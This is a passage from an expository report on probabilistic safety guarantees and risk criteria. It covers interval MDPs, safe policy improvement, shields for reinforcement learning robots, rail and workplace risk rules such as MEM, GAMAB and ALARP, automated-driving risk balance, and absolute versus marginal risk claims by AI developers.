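| CartPole, balancing a pole on a cart | 0.21 to 0.48 | 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.21 to 0.43 |

For a threshold claim, only the upper bound on the failure probability matters. It fell by more than half in both tasks, to 0.18 and 0.15, but this is still too high for a requirement that allows 0.05. The method assumes that runs in deployment resemble those in training, so its guarantee does not cover an unfamiliar site.

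### Ranges instead of estimates

Engineers who have data on individual actions can build the uncertainty into the model by using an interval MDP, which gives each probability as a range, as in the earlier example of the uncertain tunnel. If every range contains the true value, the worst case over the ranges is a lower bound on a policy's satisfaction probability. Engineers can be as confident in this bound as they are that all the ranges are right.

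Suppose the operator at Site A records 10,000 attempts at the bridge and 10,000 at the tunnel, and the observed frequencies equal the true probabilities. The operator uses these records to estimate the model's four probabilities, one for the bridge and three for the tunnel. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that Perez and colleagues also use, gives a margin of ±0.016 for each estimate, with 95% confidence that all four ranges contain the true probabilities.

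| | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Always bridge | 0.584 | 0.616 |
| Always tunnel | 0.484/0.8 = 0.605 | 0.516/0.8 = 0.645 |

The tunnel robot therefore succeeds with probability at least 0.605, and no policy at the site succeeds with probability above 0.645. The data are more than enough to show that 0.95 is infeasible, but not quite enough to show that the tunnel is better than the bridge, because the bridge's best case is higher than the tunnel's worst case. Still, the tunnel robot falls short of the optimum by at most 0.616 − 0.605 = 0.011, since the bridge is the only other serious candidate. To separate the two ranges, the operator would need about 20,600 attempts at each.

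The same data thus support both a threshold claim and an optimality claim, provided the operator has tried the alternatives. If nobody had recorded any attempts at the tunnel, its range would run from 0 to 1. The bridge robot's lower bound would not change, but the upper bound on the optimum would be 1.

The limit that Yang and colleagues found also applies to interval MDPs. If 1,000 pulls of each lever have had no effect, the range for p still includes 0. In the worst case the gate never opens, so the guaranteed probability is 0 for every policy. The best case is 1, so the bounds are correct but useless. The ranges also don't cover a change in the site, such as a new surface on the bridge, unless someone widens them to allow for it.

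### No worse than the old policy

Operators often have a working robot and want to improve it using its own records. Safe policy improvement is the problem of finding a new policy that, with high confidence, performs at least as well as the existing one or falls short by no more than a small margin. This guarantee is a baseline claim because it is relative to the existing policy.

Suppose the old robot at Site A takes the bridge nine times out of ten and otherwise takes the tunnel. After 10,000 decisions, the records contain about 1,000 tunnel attempts. The margin for the tunnel's probabilities is 0.05, and the worst-case success probability for always taking it is 0.56. This is below the old robot's success probability of 0.602, so a cautious learner keeps the old policy. After 200,000 decisions, the tunnel's worst case has risen to 0.611 and the bridge's best case has fallen to 0.604. The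 learner can now switch to the tunnel with 95% confidence that the new policy is at least as good as the old one.

In a larger model, the learner can do this state by state, changing the policy where it has plenty of data and copying the old policy everywhere else. It can also estimate a new policy's value without building a model, by giving more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would have made more likely. These weights grow in the same way as the bound in *SPoRt*. If the new policy makes each of a run's 21 actions 1.25 times as likely, that run counts as much as 108 ordinary ones, so the estimate can depend on a handful of runs.

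This caution protects the operator from a bad update, but it also preserves the old policy's weaknesses. If the old robot never used a guarded crossing, its records contain no evidence that the crossing is better.

### Regret and traps

A robot that learns while it works will make some poor choices. Regret measures the successes lost to those choices. Over n runs, it is the number of successes expected from an optimal policy, n · V*, minus the number expected from the robot. If regret grows more slowly than n, the average loss per run shrinks towards zero, and the robot eventually does almost as well as if it had started with an optimal policy for the site.

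At Site A, a run over the bridge yields on average 0.025 fewer successful deliveries than a run through the tunnel. A learner that makes 20,600 bridge runs to compare the two, and then always takes the tunnel, has a regret of about 515 deliveries, which is tiny over a million runs. The same learner enters the hazard zone about 375,000 times, but an optimal robot would have made almost all of those entries too.

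A low regret bound relies on the learner being able to recover from its mistakes. In the calculation above, someone returns the robot to the start after every run. Now suppose there is only one robot, and nobody will retrieve it. It stands before two unmarked doors. One leads to a road where it can make a delivery every day, and the other to a pit it can never leave. The robot cannot tell which is which from anything it can safely observe.

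The probabilities that the robot tries the left door first and that it tries the right door first add up to at most 1, so it tries at least one of the doors first with probability at most one half. If that door leads to the road, the robot loses on average at least half of the deliveries an optimal policy would make, however long it operates, so its regret grows in proportion to time. Refusing to choose doesn't help, because a robot that stays outside makes no deliveries.

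The pit is a trap because entering it permanently lowers the best result the robot can achieve. More data cannot solve this problem, because the robot learns what the pit does by falling in. A general regret bound must therefore assume either that there are no traps or that the learner has another source of information about them.

A trusted adviser can be such a source. Suppose a human driver can take over at the doors, never enters a trap, and chooses the best action with probability at least 0.1 at each choice. The robot hands over control wherever it is unsure and remembers what the driver does. Any action the driver takes in a given situation is safe for the robot to copy in that situation. After 44 demonstrations in the same situation, the probability that the robot has not yet seen the best action is below 1%. It can then try out the demonstrated actions and may eventually do better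 than the driver, who chose the best one only occasionally.

The driver must stay out of traps but does not have to be skilled. If the driver enters a trap even one time in a hundred, the robot may copy the fatal action, and the argument for low regret fails. An operator therefore needs a threshold claim about the driver, or about whatever component blocks dangerous actions in the driver's place, before relying on the regret bound.

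## Shields with relative and absolute limits

A shield is software that blocks or replaces a policy's actions at run time when they are too risky. It can keep a learning robot out of traps, as a human driver can by taking over at dangerous moments. Because a shield works with any policy, engineers can retrain the robot without rebuilding the shield, and they never have to examine the neural network.

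Some shields give the policy a list of allowed actions to choose from. Others let the policy choose first and replace the choice if it isn't on the list. Either way, the designers need a rule for which actions to allow.

### The best safety still reachable

Most shields rate an action by the probability that the robot stays out of the hazard zone if it takes that action now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. Let B(s) be the highest probability of staying out of the hazard zone from state s. An action's value is then the expected value of B(s′), where s′ is the next state after the action.

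At Site A, B is 1 at the depot, 0 in the hazard zone and 1 at the start, where the robot can wait forever. The bridge therefore has value 0.6, waiting has value 1, and the tunnel has value

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7.

A robot that always takes the tunnel has only a 0.625 probability of staying safe. The tunnel's value is higher because the calculation assumes the robot will stay at the start if it returns there. The value measures how safe the robot could still be, so it may greatly overstate how safe the robot will be.

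### The two rules

An absolute rule allows an action if its value is at least a fixed number λ. A relative rule allows it if its value is at least λ times the value of the safest action available. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) compares the two for λ = 0.6 in a state where the safest action has value 0.75. The absolute rule allows actions with values of at least 0.6, and the relative rule allows those with values of at least 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. Since no value exceeds 1, any action that passes the absolute rule also passes the relative one.

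The relative approach dates from 2018. The δ-shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) compares risks instead of safety probabilities. It allows an action if δ times the action's risk is no more than the lowest risk available, so it allows only the safest actions at δ = 1 and every action at δ = 0.

The table gives the lowest value that each rule accepts.

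| Value of the safest action | Absolute, λ = 0.6 | Relative safety, λ = 0.6 | Relative risk, δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.594 | 0.983 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.583 |
| 0.5 | No action passes | 0.3 | 0.167 |

Both relative rules become more lenient as the situation gets worse. The δ-shield is very strict where the robot could be almost perfectly safe and very lenient where every action is dangerous. If some action has no risk, the δ-shield blocks every risky action for any δ above 0. The choice between counting successes and counting failures therefore matters as much here as it did for optimality claims.

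Jansen and colleagues tested their shield, which looked ten steps ahead, on the arcade game Pac-Man. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the learner's win rate during training from 4% to 84%. In a larger maze with three ghosts, the rate rose only from 1% to 7%, because ten steps were too few to avoid being encircled. They also loosened the shield whenever the learner stopped making progress, so even the relative limit was not fixed.

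### When no action passes

Suppose a robot's safest route leads to a safe corridor with probability 0.9 and to an icy ledge with probability 0.1. On the ledge, the best action keeps the robot safe with probability 0.5. The route keeps the robot safe with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, so it meets an absolute limit of 0.95. If the robot ends up on the ledge, no action meets the limit, but the robot still has to act.

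The robot's arrival on the ledge doesn't contradict the original 0.95, which already allowed for that bad luck. But a threshold that is feasible at the start can become infeasible later, so a shield that applies it again in every state needs a fallback for when no action meets it. Jansen and colleagues avoided absolute thresholds partly for this reason, since the safest action always passes under a relative rule.

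Cano Córdoba allows only the safest actions in such states. Two shields from 2026 are slightly more lenient. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from recorded data, using an interval MDP to allow for uncertainty. The shield allows an action if the robot could still reach its target safely with probability above 1 − θ, even in the worst case. Their formal guarantee assumes that every state has such an action. If a state has none, the shield finds the action whose probability is closest to the threshold and allows every action within a margin κ of that probability. In their experiments, θ was 0.2 or 0.01, and κ was between 0.01 and 0.05.

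The shield helped most when data were scarce. In a maze with two ghosts, the researchers trained policies 1,000 times for each amount of data. The ten worst shielded policies did better on average than the unshielded policies as a whole.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar fallback in a shield that is updated while the robot learns. By default, the shield allows actions that leave at least a 0.95 chance of staying safe for the next 100 steps. If there are none, it allows actions whose chance of staying safe is within 0.01 of the highest available.

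A fallback of this kind replaces an absolute limit with a relative one in the most dangerous states. A shield with a stated limit of 0.95 may apply the relative rule most of the time. This happened in one of the test environments, where an aircraft had to avoid another aircraft that changed altitude at random. The final policies were unsafe in 8.3% of runs on average, above the nominal limit of 5%. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the learner found an imperfect route early on, and the shield later kept it there because the data made less explored routes look riskier.

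The same shield was very effective in other environments. In one where the robot had to collect rewards near a gravity well, it reduced unsafe runs from 99.2% to about 4%, although the robot also collected much less reward. In another, the robot chose between a safe road and a more rewarding one that might lead to an unsafe state within the next 100 steps. Shields that looked 75 steps ahead or fewer let the robot take the risky road, and 40.1% of runs were unsafe. No runs were unsafe when the shield looked 100 steps ahead.

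A safety case that relies on such a shield should therefore report how often the fallback applies and how far ahead the shield looks, as well as the nominal limit.

### Why limits on single steps do not limit the run

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) gives a small example with two choices. It can be pictured as a robot that has to cover three stretches of road. On each of the first two, the robot can take a safe detour or a short cut that ends in the hazard zone with probability 0.1. The third stretch has no detour and also ends in the hazard zone with probability 0.1.

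| Route | Probability of entering the hazard zone |
|---|---|
| Both detours | 0.1 |
| One detour and one short cut | 0.19 |
| Both short cuts | 0.271 |

Suppose the limit is 0.2 for the whole run. At the first short cut, the robot could still take the detour later, so the short cut's value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the robot gets through, the second short cut also has value 0.81, because only the third stretch remains. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows both, since half of each short cut's risk of 0.19 is below the lowest available risk of 0.1. The robot may therefore take both and exceed the limit.

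The absolute rule has the same flaw. Both short cuts have values above 0.8, so a shield that requires at least 0.8 at every step allows a run that is safe with probability only 0.729. An absolute limit on each step therefore does not guarantee that the whole run meets that limit. The check at each step leaves out the risk that the robot has already taken and assumes that the robot will be careful from then on.

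Cano Córdoba shows that the gap between the limit and the run's actual safety can be as wide as possible. Suppose a robot can leave by a gate that is safe with probability 0.99, or try a path that ends in the hazard zone with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns the robot to where it started. The path's value is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, so it passes both an absolute limit of 0.85 and a relative limit of 0.9. But a robot that takes the path every time is certain to enter the hazard zone eventually.

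Jansen and colleagues acknowledged that a series of bad choices could defeat their shield. They considered rating each action by the worst the robot might do afterwards. This would give a real bound, but they noted that it might block too many actions, or even all of them. At Site A, this method gives even waiting a value of 0.6, because the robot might take the bridge next. With a limit of 0.95, the shield would block waiting, although a robot that waits forever is perfectly safe.

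### An impossibility theorem

Ideally, a shield would keep every policy within the limit for the whole run and never interfere with a policy that already meets it. If the limit is zero risk and some policy can achieve that, such a shield exists. It allows exactly those actions after which it is still possible to guarantee the robot's safety. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield meets both requirements.

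In the example for a limit of 0.5, the robot reaches a fork and goes left or right at random, with equal probability. On each side, one action is perfectly safe and the other is fatal.

| Policy | Probability of a fatal outcome | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal action on neither side | 0 | Yes |
| Fatal action on the left only | 0.5 | Yes |
| Fatal action on the right only | 0.5 | Yes |
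| Fatal action on both sides | 1 | No |

A shield that enforces the limit must interfere with the last policy on at least one side. Suppose it interferes on the left. The policy that takes the fatal action only on the left has behaved identically up to that point, so the shield interferes with it too, even though that policy is within the limit. The same argument applies on the right.

The limit is difficult for a shield to enforce because it concerns all the runs a policy might have, while the shield responds only to the current one. An engineer who had the whole policy in advance could compute its satisfaction probability and would not need to guess what it does in the other runs. A shield is convenient because it works without this information, but the theorem shows what is lost by doing so.

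### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues propose two shields, each of which retains one half of the ideal. Both keep a running total over the steps of the run, but they make different assumptions about the runs that did not happen.

The optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have taken the safest actions everywhere else. It adds up the extra risk of each choice, weighted by the probability of reaching that point, and blocks any choice that takes the total above the allowance. On the three-stretch road, the lowest possible risk is 0.1 and the limit is 0.2, so the allowance is 0.1. The first short cut adds 0.09, so the shield allows it. The second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 and bring the total to 0.171, so the shield requires the detour.

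The pessimistic shield assumes the worst case everywhere else. The highest possible risk on this road is 0.271, so the robot must first earn a credit of 0.071 by acting safely. The first short cut earns no credit, so the shield blocks it. The detour lowers the highest possible risk to 0.19 and earns a credit of 0.081, after which the shield allows the second short cut. With either shield, a robot that tries to take both short cuts can take only one, and its total risk is 0.19.

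The shields' guarantees differ at the fork. The optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that meets the limit, but it ensures only that the choices along any one run are consistent with some safe policy. It allows the fatal action on either branch because the robot might have been careful on the other, so it also allows a policy that takes the fatal action on both and is certain to fail. With ten equally likely branches and a limit of 0.1, it would allow the fatal action in all ten.

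The pessimistic shield guarantees that every policy stays within the limit, but it blocks the fatal action on both sides of the fork. It is guaranteed to leave a choice unchanged only if no unsafe policy could have made the same choices so far.

A saturated shield also guarantees the limit, and no safe shield allows everything it allows and more. It therefore combines an absolute guarantee of safety with a relative guarantee of permissiveness. At the fork, it might allow the fatal action only on the left, only on the right, or with probability up to one half on each side. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists. There are usually many, but no known algorithm constructs one in general.

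In practice, the procedure approaches a saturated shield gradually. It starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and goes through a log of the policy's choices. It adds each choice to the allowed set if the worst policy that the enlarged shield would permit still meets the limit. The order matters because an unimportant choice early in the log can use up allowed risk and leave too little for a more important choice later.

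The designers can also build the shield while the robot works, provided that they update it only between runs. If they updated it during runs at the fork, the shield would allow a robot on the left to take the fatal action, because that action alone would fit within the limit. In another run, starting from the same initial shield, it would allow a robot on the right to do the same. The shield would therefore allow the policy that always fails.

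### What the shields allowed in tests

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a slippery corridor, a power management problem and two drone delivery tasks. The table shows results for policies that pursued the task's reward and ignored safety. Each cell gives the probability of reaching a bad state, followed by the share of choices the shield allowed. The classical shield permits only the safest actions. The additive δ-shield allows a fixed amount of extra risk at each step, and the online shield grows between runs.

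| Task and limit | No shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 0.1 | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | 0.100; 20% |
| Power management, 0.01 | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.010; 79% |
| Smaller drone task, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.160; 54% |
| Larger drone task, 0.2 | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.197; 73% |

The additive δ-shield often blocked either almost every risky choice or nothing. In the power management problem, it left the policy's risk at 48 times the limit. In the larger drone task, it stayed within the limit and allowed more choices than the online shield, but its rule did not guarantee this. The ordinary δ-shield never allowed a risky choice, because every task had a policy with no risk. The pessimistic shield was also too conservative to be very useful, and the optimistic one had no advantage over the additive δ-shield.

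The online shield sometimes improved little on the classical one. In the smaller drone task, both shields allowed 72% of choices when policies acted at random. Random behavior rarely repeats, which probably makes a log of past choices less helpful. A version that ignored history was usually more restrictive, though it did better in some power management tests.

The online shield handled at least 700 decisions per second and used less than 500 megabytes of extra memory. When the researchers built shields from logs, 40,000 steps were usually enough to get close to the highest share of allowed choices.

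### A risk budget for the whole run

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, had already found another way to enforce a fixed limit. They look for the policy that earns the most reward among those that reach an unsafe state with probability at most p.

Their method adds a number to each state, which works as a risk budget for the rest of the run. The robot starts with budget p. Whenever it acts, it must also choose a budget for each state that it might reach next. Two conditions apply:

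- the average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the states, must not exceed the current budget;
- no state may receive a budget below the lowest risk achievable from there.

An unsafe state requires a budget of 1. On the three-stretch road with p = 0.2, a robot that takes the first short cut must set aside 0.1 × 1 for the chance of entering the hazard zone. That leaves at most 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111, for the second stretch. The second short cut requires 0.19, so the robot can't take it. If the robot takes the first detour, it keeps the full 0.2 and can take the second short cut.

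At the fork, a robot with a budget of 0.5 has to divide it before its direction is known. It can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, the reverse, or 0.5 to each. The method avoids the impossibility theorem by requiring the policy to declare in advance how much risk it will take on each branch. An existing policy that does not declare this cannot work with the shield unchanged, so the designers train the policy with the budgets in place.

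Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that follows the budget rules and chooses actions using only the current state and budget meets the limit for the whole run. This includes the poor policies the robot tries during training. They also prove that the best policy under these rules is the best of all policies that meet the limit, if the rules use the exact values of the lowest achievable risks. If they use close upper bounds instead, that policy is nearly the best, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

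They tested the method with limits from 0.001 to 0.05 on tasks that included a Pac-Man maze with more than 100,000 states relevant to safety. The shielded learner stayed within the limit throughout training in every task. It usually learned somewhat more slowly than an unshielded one, and much more slowly where the direct route to the goal led through lava. Two standard methods that build the safety limit into training also seemed to learn to stay within the limit, but neither earned good rewards in every task.

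The guarantee depends on knowing the probabilities that affect safety and on a feasible limit. If the courier at Site A is not allowed to wait, a limit of 0.05 on the hazard is infeasible, so no absolute shield exists. A relative shield with λ = 0.95 would still exist and would allow both the tunnel and the bridge.

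## Fixed limits and comparisons in safety engineering

Engineers who build railways, power stations and oil platforms had to choose between fixed limits and comparisons long before the designers of shields did. An annex to the European rail standard *EN 50126-2* (2017), which was confirmed in May 2026 after a review, describes three ways to define acceptable risk, known as MEM, GAMAB and ALARP. MEM sets a fixed ceiling on risk, GAMAB compares a new system with an existing one, and ALARP tests whether anyone could reasonably do more to reduce the risk.

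### MEM: a ceiling from natural mortality

MEM stands for minimum endogenous mortality, the death rate from natural causes at the age when it is lowest. Knochenhauer, Persson and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Risk Criteria in Safety-Critical Industries*, explain how German rail engineers turn it into a limit. In well-developed countries the rate is lowest between the ages of 5 and 15, at about 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year. The rule assumes that everyone lives with 20 technical systems at once, and allows each system to add 5% of that rate:

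0.05 × 2 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year,

or about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Twenty systems at the ceiling would together double a child's natural risk of death.

A claim that a railway meets MEM is a threshold claim. The threshold comes from a comparison with illness, but it doesn't depend on how safe other railways are or on what the designers could have built instead.

### GAMAB: at least as good as before

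GAMAB stands for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good". Under this French rule, a new rail system must carry no more total risk than any equivalent existing one. Because the rule limits total risk, designers may accept more risk from one hazard if they remove at least as much elsewhere.

This is a baseline claim, like the one in safe policy improvement, and it inherits the faults of its baseline. It also requires people to agree on the baseline. Knochenhauer and colleagues describe how the German and French railways each used past accidents to calculate a target for the European Train Control System, which supervises train speeds. Their answers differed widely, so they negotiated a figure of 2 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per train per hour, which became a legal requirement. Suppliers now have to meet this fixed threshold, although the calculations behind it began as comparisons.

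### ALARP: as low as reasonably practicable

ALARP comes from British law. In a 1949 case about a coal mine, the Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer may refuse a safety measure only if that burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

To compare the two sides, regulators and companies use a "value of preventing a fatality". This is what society will pay for small reductions in many people's risk that add up to one death avoided, not the price of any particular life. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, put it at about £1 million in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The figure was about £1.6 million when Jack's *Railway industry guidance on managing risks* described British rail practice.

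If a measure prevents D expected deaths a year and v is the value of preventing one, its benefit is v · D. The employer must take any measure that costs less than this, and may have to take one that costs somewhat more. How much more is disputed. HSE says that a regulator can deliberately favour safety in this comparison. According to Jack, the rail industry compares the cost with v · D, not a multiple of it, and reads "gross" as an allowance for uncertain estimates.

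ALARP resembles an optimality claim because it compares a design with the available alternatives. But the shortfall it permits depends on cost, whereas an optimality claim uses a fixed ε. The alternatives also include everything the operator could do, such as building a crossing or fitting an ice sensor. A proof that the tunnel robot's policy is the best one at Site A therefore doesn't show that the operator has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

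On its own, ALARP sets no upper limit on risk, so a very dangerous design would pass if every remedy were expensive enough. To prevent this, HSE applies ALARP below a ceiling in its tolerability of risk framework.

| Individual risk of death per year | Region | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable | The activity must change or stop, save in exceptional cases |
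| Between that limit and 1 in a million | Tolerable | The operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | HSE usually asks for no more, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

The framework grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. According to HSE, Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that the agency publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE treats the numbers as guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. In practice, therefore, the duty to keep reducing risk usually requires more than the limits do. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidance for inspectors, but had no plans to change the framework's principles.

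### The three rules at the courier's sites

Suppose each site makes 1,000 runs a year near a single worker, and a robot has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing that worker each time it enters the hazard zone. At Site A, the operator replaces a robot that always takes the bridge with one that always takes the tunnel. At Site B, assume that every failed run ends in the hazard zone.

| Robot | Hazard entries per year | Worker's risk of death per year | HSE's limit of 0.001 |
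|---|---|---|---|
| Old bridge robot, Site A | 400 | 0.004 | Fails |
| New tunnel robot, Site A | 375 | 0.00375 | Fails |
| Learned policy, Site B | 30 | 0.0003 | Passes |
| Optimal policy, Site B | 10 | 0.0001 | Passes |

The tunnel robot passes GAMAB because it is slightly safer than the robot it replaces. It is also the best possible robot at Site A, but the worker's risk is nearly four times the ceiling.

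The learned policy's risk at Site B is well below the ceiling, but its operator may still have to reduce it further. Suppose another round of training would produce the optimal policy and prevent 0.0002 expected deaths a year, a benefit of £200 a year at HSE's 2001 value for preventing a death. If the training costs £1,000 and its results last ten years, it costs £100 a year, so the operator would have to do it. Eliminating the remaining risk would then be worth £100 a year. A fence that did this for £5,000 a year would cost fifty times its benefit, so the operator could reasonably refuse to build it.

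### Three routes to acceptance in European rail

Under a rail safety regulation from the European Union (2013), a company that makes a significant change to a railway can show that a risk is acceptable by following a code of practice, comparing the system with a reference system, or estimating the risk explicitly. The company chooses the method, and the independent assessor may not impose one.

A code of practice is a recognized set of rules for controlling a hazard. *Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014) gives the example of train braking. If the law prescribes a deceleration and a new train's brakes achieve it, the risk is acceptable and nobody has to calculate a probability. The company relies on the people who wrote the rules to have judged the risk correctly, and makes neither a threshold claim about risk nor a comparison itself.

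A reference system is an existing system used for comparison. Its functions, interfaces, operating conditions and environmental conditions must be similar to those of the new system. It must also have proved acceptably safe in use and still be safe enough to gain approval today. This last condition closes the gap that let the tunnel robot pass. The old bridge robot is a valid baseline if GAMAB is treated only as a comparison, but at four times the ceiling it could hardly serve as a reference system. As with the lower bound q on the optimum, the absolute conclusion depends on an absolute fact about the baseline.

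Explicit risk estimation is for hazards that the other two methods don't cover. For failures of technical systems, the regulation sets two targets:

- at most 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour, if a failure could lead directly to an accident that typically affects many people and kills several;
- at most 10⁻⁷ per operating hour, if it could lead directly to an accident that typically affects very few people and kills at least one.

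A company that demonstrates the relevant rate does not have to reduce the associated risk further, whereas the duty to improve continues below HSE's ceiling. Comparisons with existing safety can also change the targets. A country may demand a stricter target to preserve its existing level of safety, and a company may use a looser one for a specific hazard if it can show that the existing level will not fall.

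Testing alone can hardly establish such rates. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour requires, by a rule of thumb, about 30 million hours of testing without a failure, or some 3,400 years. Engineers instead combine the failure rates of components in a fault tree, a diagram of how small failures lead to a large one. Van Veen warns that for a completely new system, much of the data is educated guesses and the analysis omits any hazard that nobody imagined.

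Besides achieving a low failure rate, the company must control systematic faults, which are built into a design and cause failures whenever particular inputs or conditions occur. A neural network that mistakes a certain kind of ice for dry ground has such a fault. The regulation therefore requires recognized safety and quality processes that are strict enough for the target.

### The Swiss procedure

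*A possible universal approach for risk assessments* (Bianco, Mariani and Schlatter, 2016) describes how the signalling department of the Swiss Federal Railways tests against a fixed limit and then considers costs.

Engineers estimate the collective risk of a hazard, which is its frequency multiplied by the number of deaths it causes. They then divide this risk among the people who bear it, using regular commuters to represent passengers. A passenger's risk of death may not exceed 10⁻⁵ a year, the MEM figure, and a train driver's may not exceed 10⁻⁴. Above these limits, safety measures are compulsory whatever they cost. Bianco and colleagues report that passengers are usually within their limit and that railway workers exceed theirs more often.

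Once everyone is within the limits, the engineers apply ALARP to the collective risk. They express this risk in money and compare each measure's benefit with its annual cost, including maintenance and a share of the initial investment. The best measure is the one with the smallest sum of remaining risk and cost.

The conversion gives large accidents extra weight through a factor of 0.8 times the square root of the number of deaths, so one accident that kills 25 people counts five times as much as 25 accidents that kill one person each. Bianco and colleagues call this weighting controversial. But Jack reports that people in a British study for the rail industry placed no higher value on preventing one large accident than on preventing the same number of single deaths.

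The courier example shows why the procedure needs both steps. Suppose five workers at Site A share the dangerous post equally. Each now has a risk of 0.00075 a year, which is below HSE's limit of 0.001. The robot is no safer, and the expected number of deaths is still 0.00375. The limit on individual risk no longer rules out the robot, but the collective calculation still counts every expected death. The individual limit is also needed, because ALARP alone sets no maximum risk for any one person.

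The result in this example also depends on which limit applies. At Site B, the learned policy's risk of 0.0003 is within the British limit for workers but is three times the Swiss limit for drivers. Under the Swiss limit, the extra training would be compulsory whatever it cost. Knochenhauer and colleagues note that offshore oil companies in Norway have to set their own limits. A safety case that reports only that a system is "within the limit" therefore leaves out who chose the limit and why.

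Radiation protection in Britain also applies fixed limits first. According to *Radiological protection of people and the environment*, nobody may pursue an option that in normal operation would expose a member of the public to more than 1 millisievert a year, or an adult worker to more than 20.

### Safer than a human driver

The baseline claim in automated driving is called a positive risk balance. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) concluded that authorities should license automated vehicles only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, consider this condition necessary but not sufficient.

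One difficulty is finding a fair baseline. It is unfair to compare a new automated car on empty city streets in good weather with the average human driver, because that average includes people who drive 12-year-old cars, drive in snow or drive drunk. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest type. An automated car could therefore seem several times safer than a human driver just because it uses safer roads.

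Better equipment can also make an automated driver look safer than a human driver when it is not. Suppose every automated car has automatic emergency braking and most older cars do not. The automated cars might have fewer crashes than the average car, but more than they would have with a human driving. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis by Goodall in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than with it off.

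Deaths are also too rare for a quick test. Koopman and Widen use a US figure of one death per 74 million miles. At that rate, a developer's cars would need to drive about 222 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. Software updates complicate the count, because each one may change how the cars drive.

The main objection to relying on an average, even a correct and well-supported one, is that a fall in total harm can hide an increase for a particular group. Koopman and Widen quote Goodall's example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. The risk balance is positive because 900 lives are saved overall, but pedestrians are worse off, and many of them gain nothing from the safer cars. GAMAB permits the same exchange because it compares only overall risk.

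One answer is to require that no group be worse off. A 2020 European Commission report recommends this for categories of road user. The test resembles dominance between strategies, because the new system must do at least as well for every group, not just in total. But it requires enough data on each group, and its result depends on how finely the population is divided. Applied strictly, it would also keep human drivers on the road even when replacing them would save 900 lives. Those who favor early deployment argue that any measurable fall in deaths justifies it.

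However, the pedestrian deaths might be avoidable at a modest cost, which a comparison with human drivers would not show. ALARP requires checking whether they are. Under HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, inspectors consider the people at greatest risk and count any risk that a safety measure transfers to others.

An acceptable average risk can still leave some people in too much danger. In the late 1990s, domestic gas in Britain killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year, which is below HSE's level for broadly acceptable risk. But some landlords skipped simple safety checks and left their tenants, often young people, in greater danger, so HSE took enforcement action and publicized the need for annual checks.

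## Absolute and marginal risk claims by frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, also have to choose between fixed limits and comparisons. Lee and colleagues, who reviewed 112 studies to classify the parts of AI safety cases, call these absolute and marginal safety claims. An absolute claim is that a system is acceptably safe for a specified purpose, while a marginal claim is that it is at least as safe as some other system. Lee and colleagues suggest marginal claims where nobody can quantify absolute safety.

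Developers write more often about risk than about guarantees. A system's absolute risk is the risk it poses with its safeguards in place, whatever other systems do. Its marginal risk is the risk it adds to what other systems or existing tools already pose.

Lee and colleagues illustrate a marginal claim with a government pilot in which an AI model replaced one of the two people who score bids for public contracts. Bids have no correct score, so the researchers measured how consistent the two reviewers were with each other. On 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency rate was 3.0% for two humans and 2.8% for a human and the model. That difference is less than half a bid out of 200, so the two processes look about equally consistent.

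The study also checks the result against a tolerance of 5%, but it conflates the two kinds of claim. If 5% limits the new process's own rate, it is an absolute threshold, and 2.8% meets it. If 5% limits the difference between the two processes, as in the study's general template, then with a human rate of 3%, the new process could be inconsistent 8% of the time and still pass.

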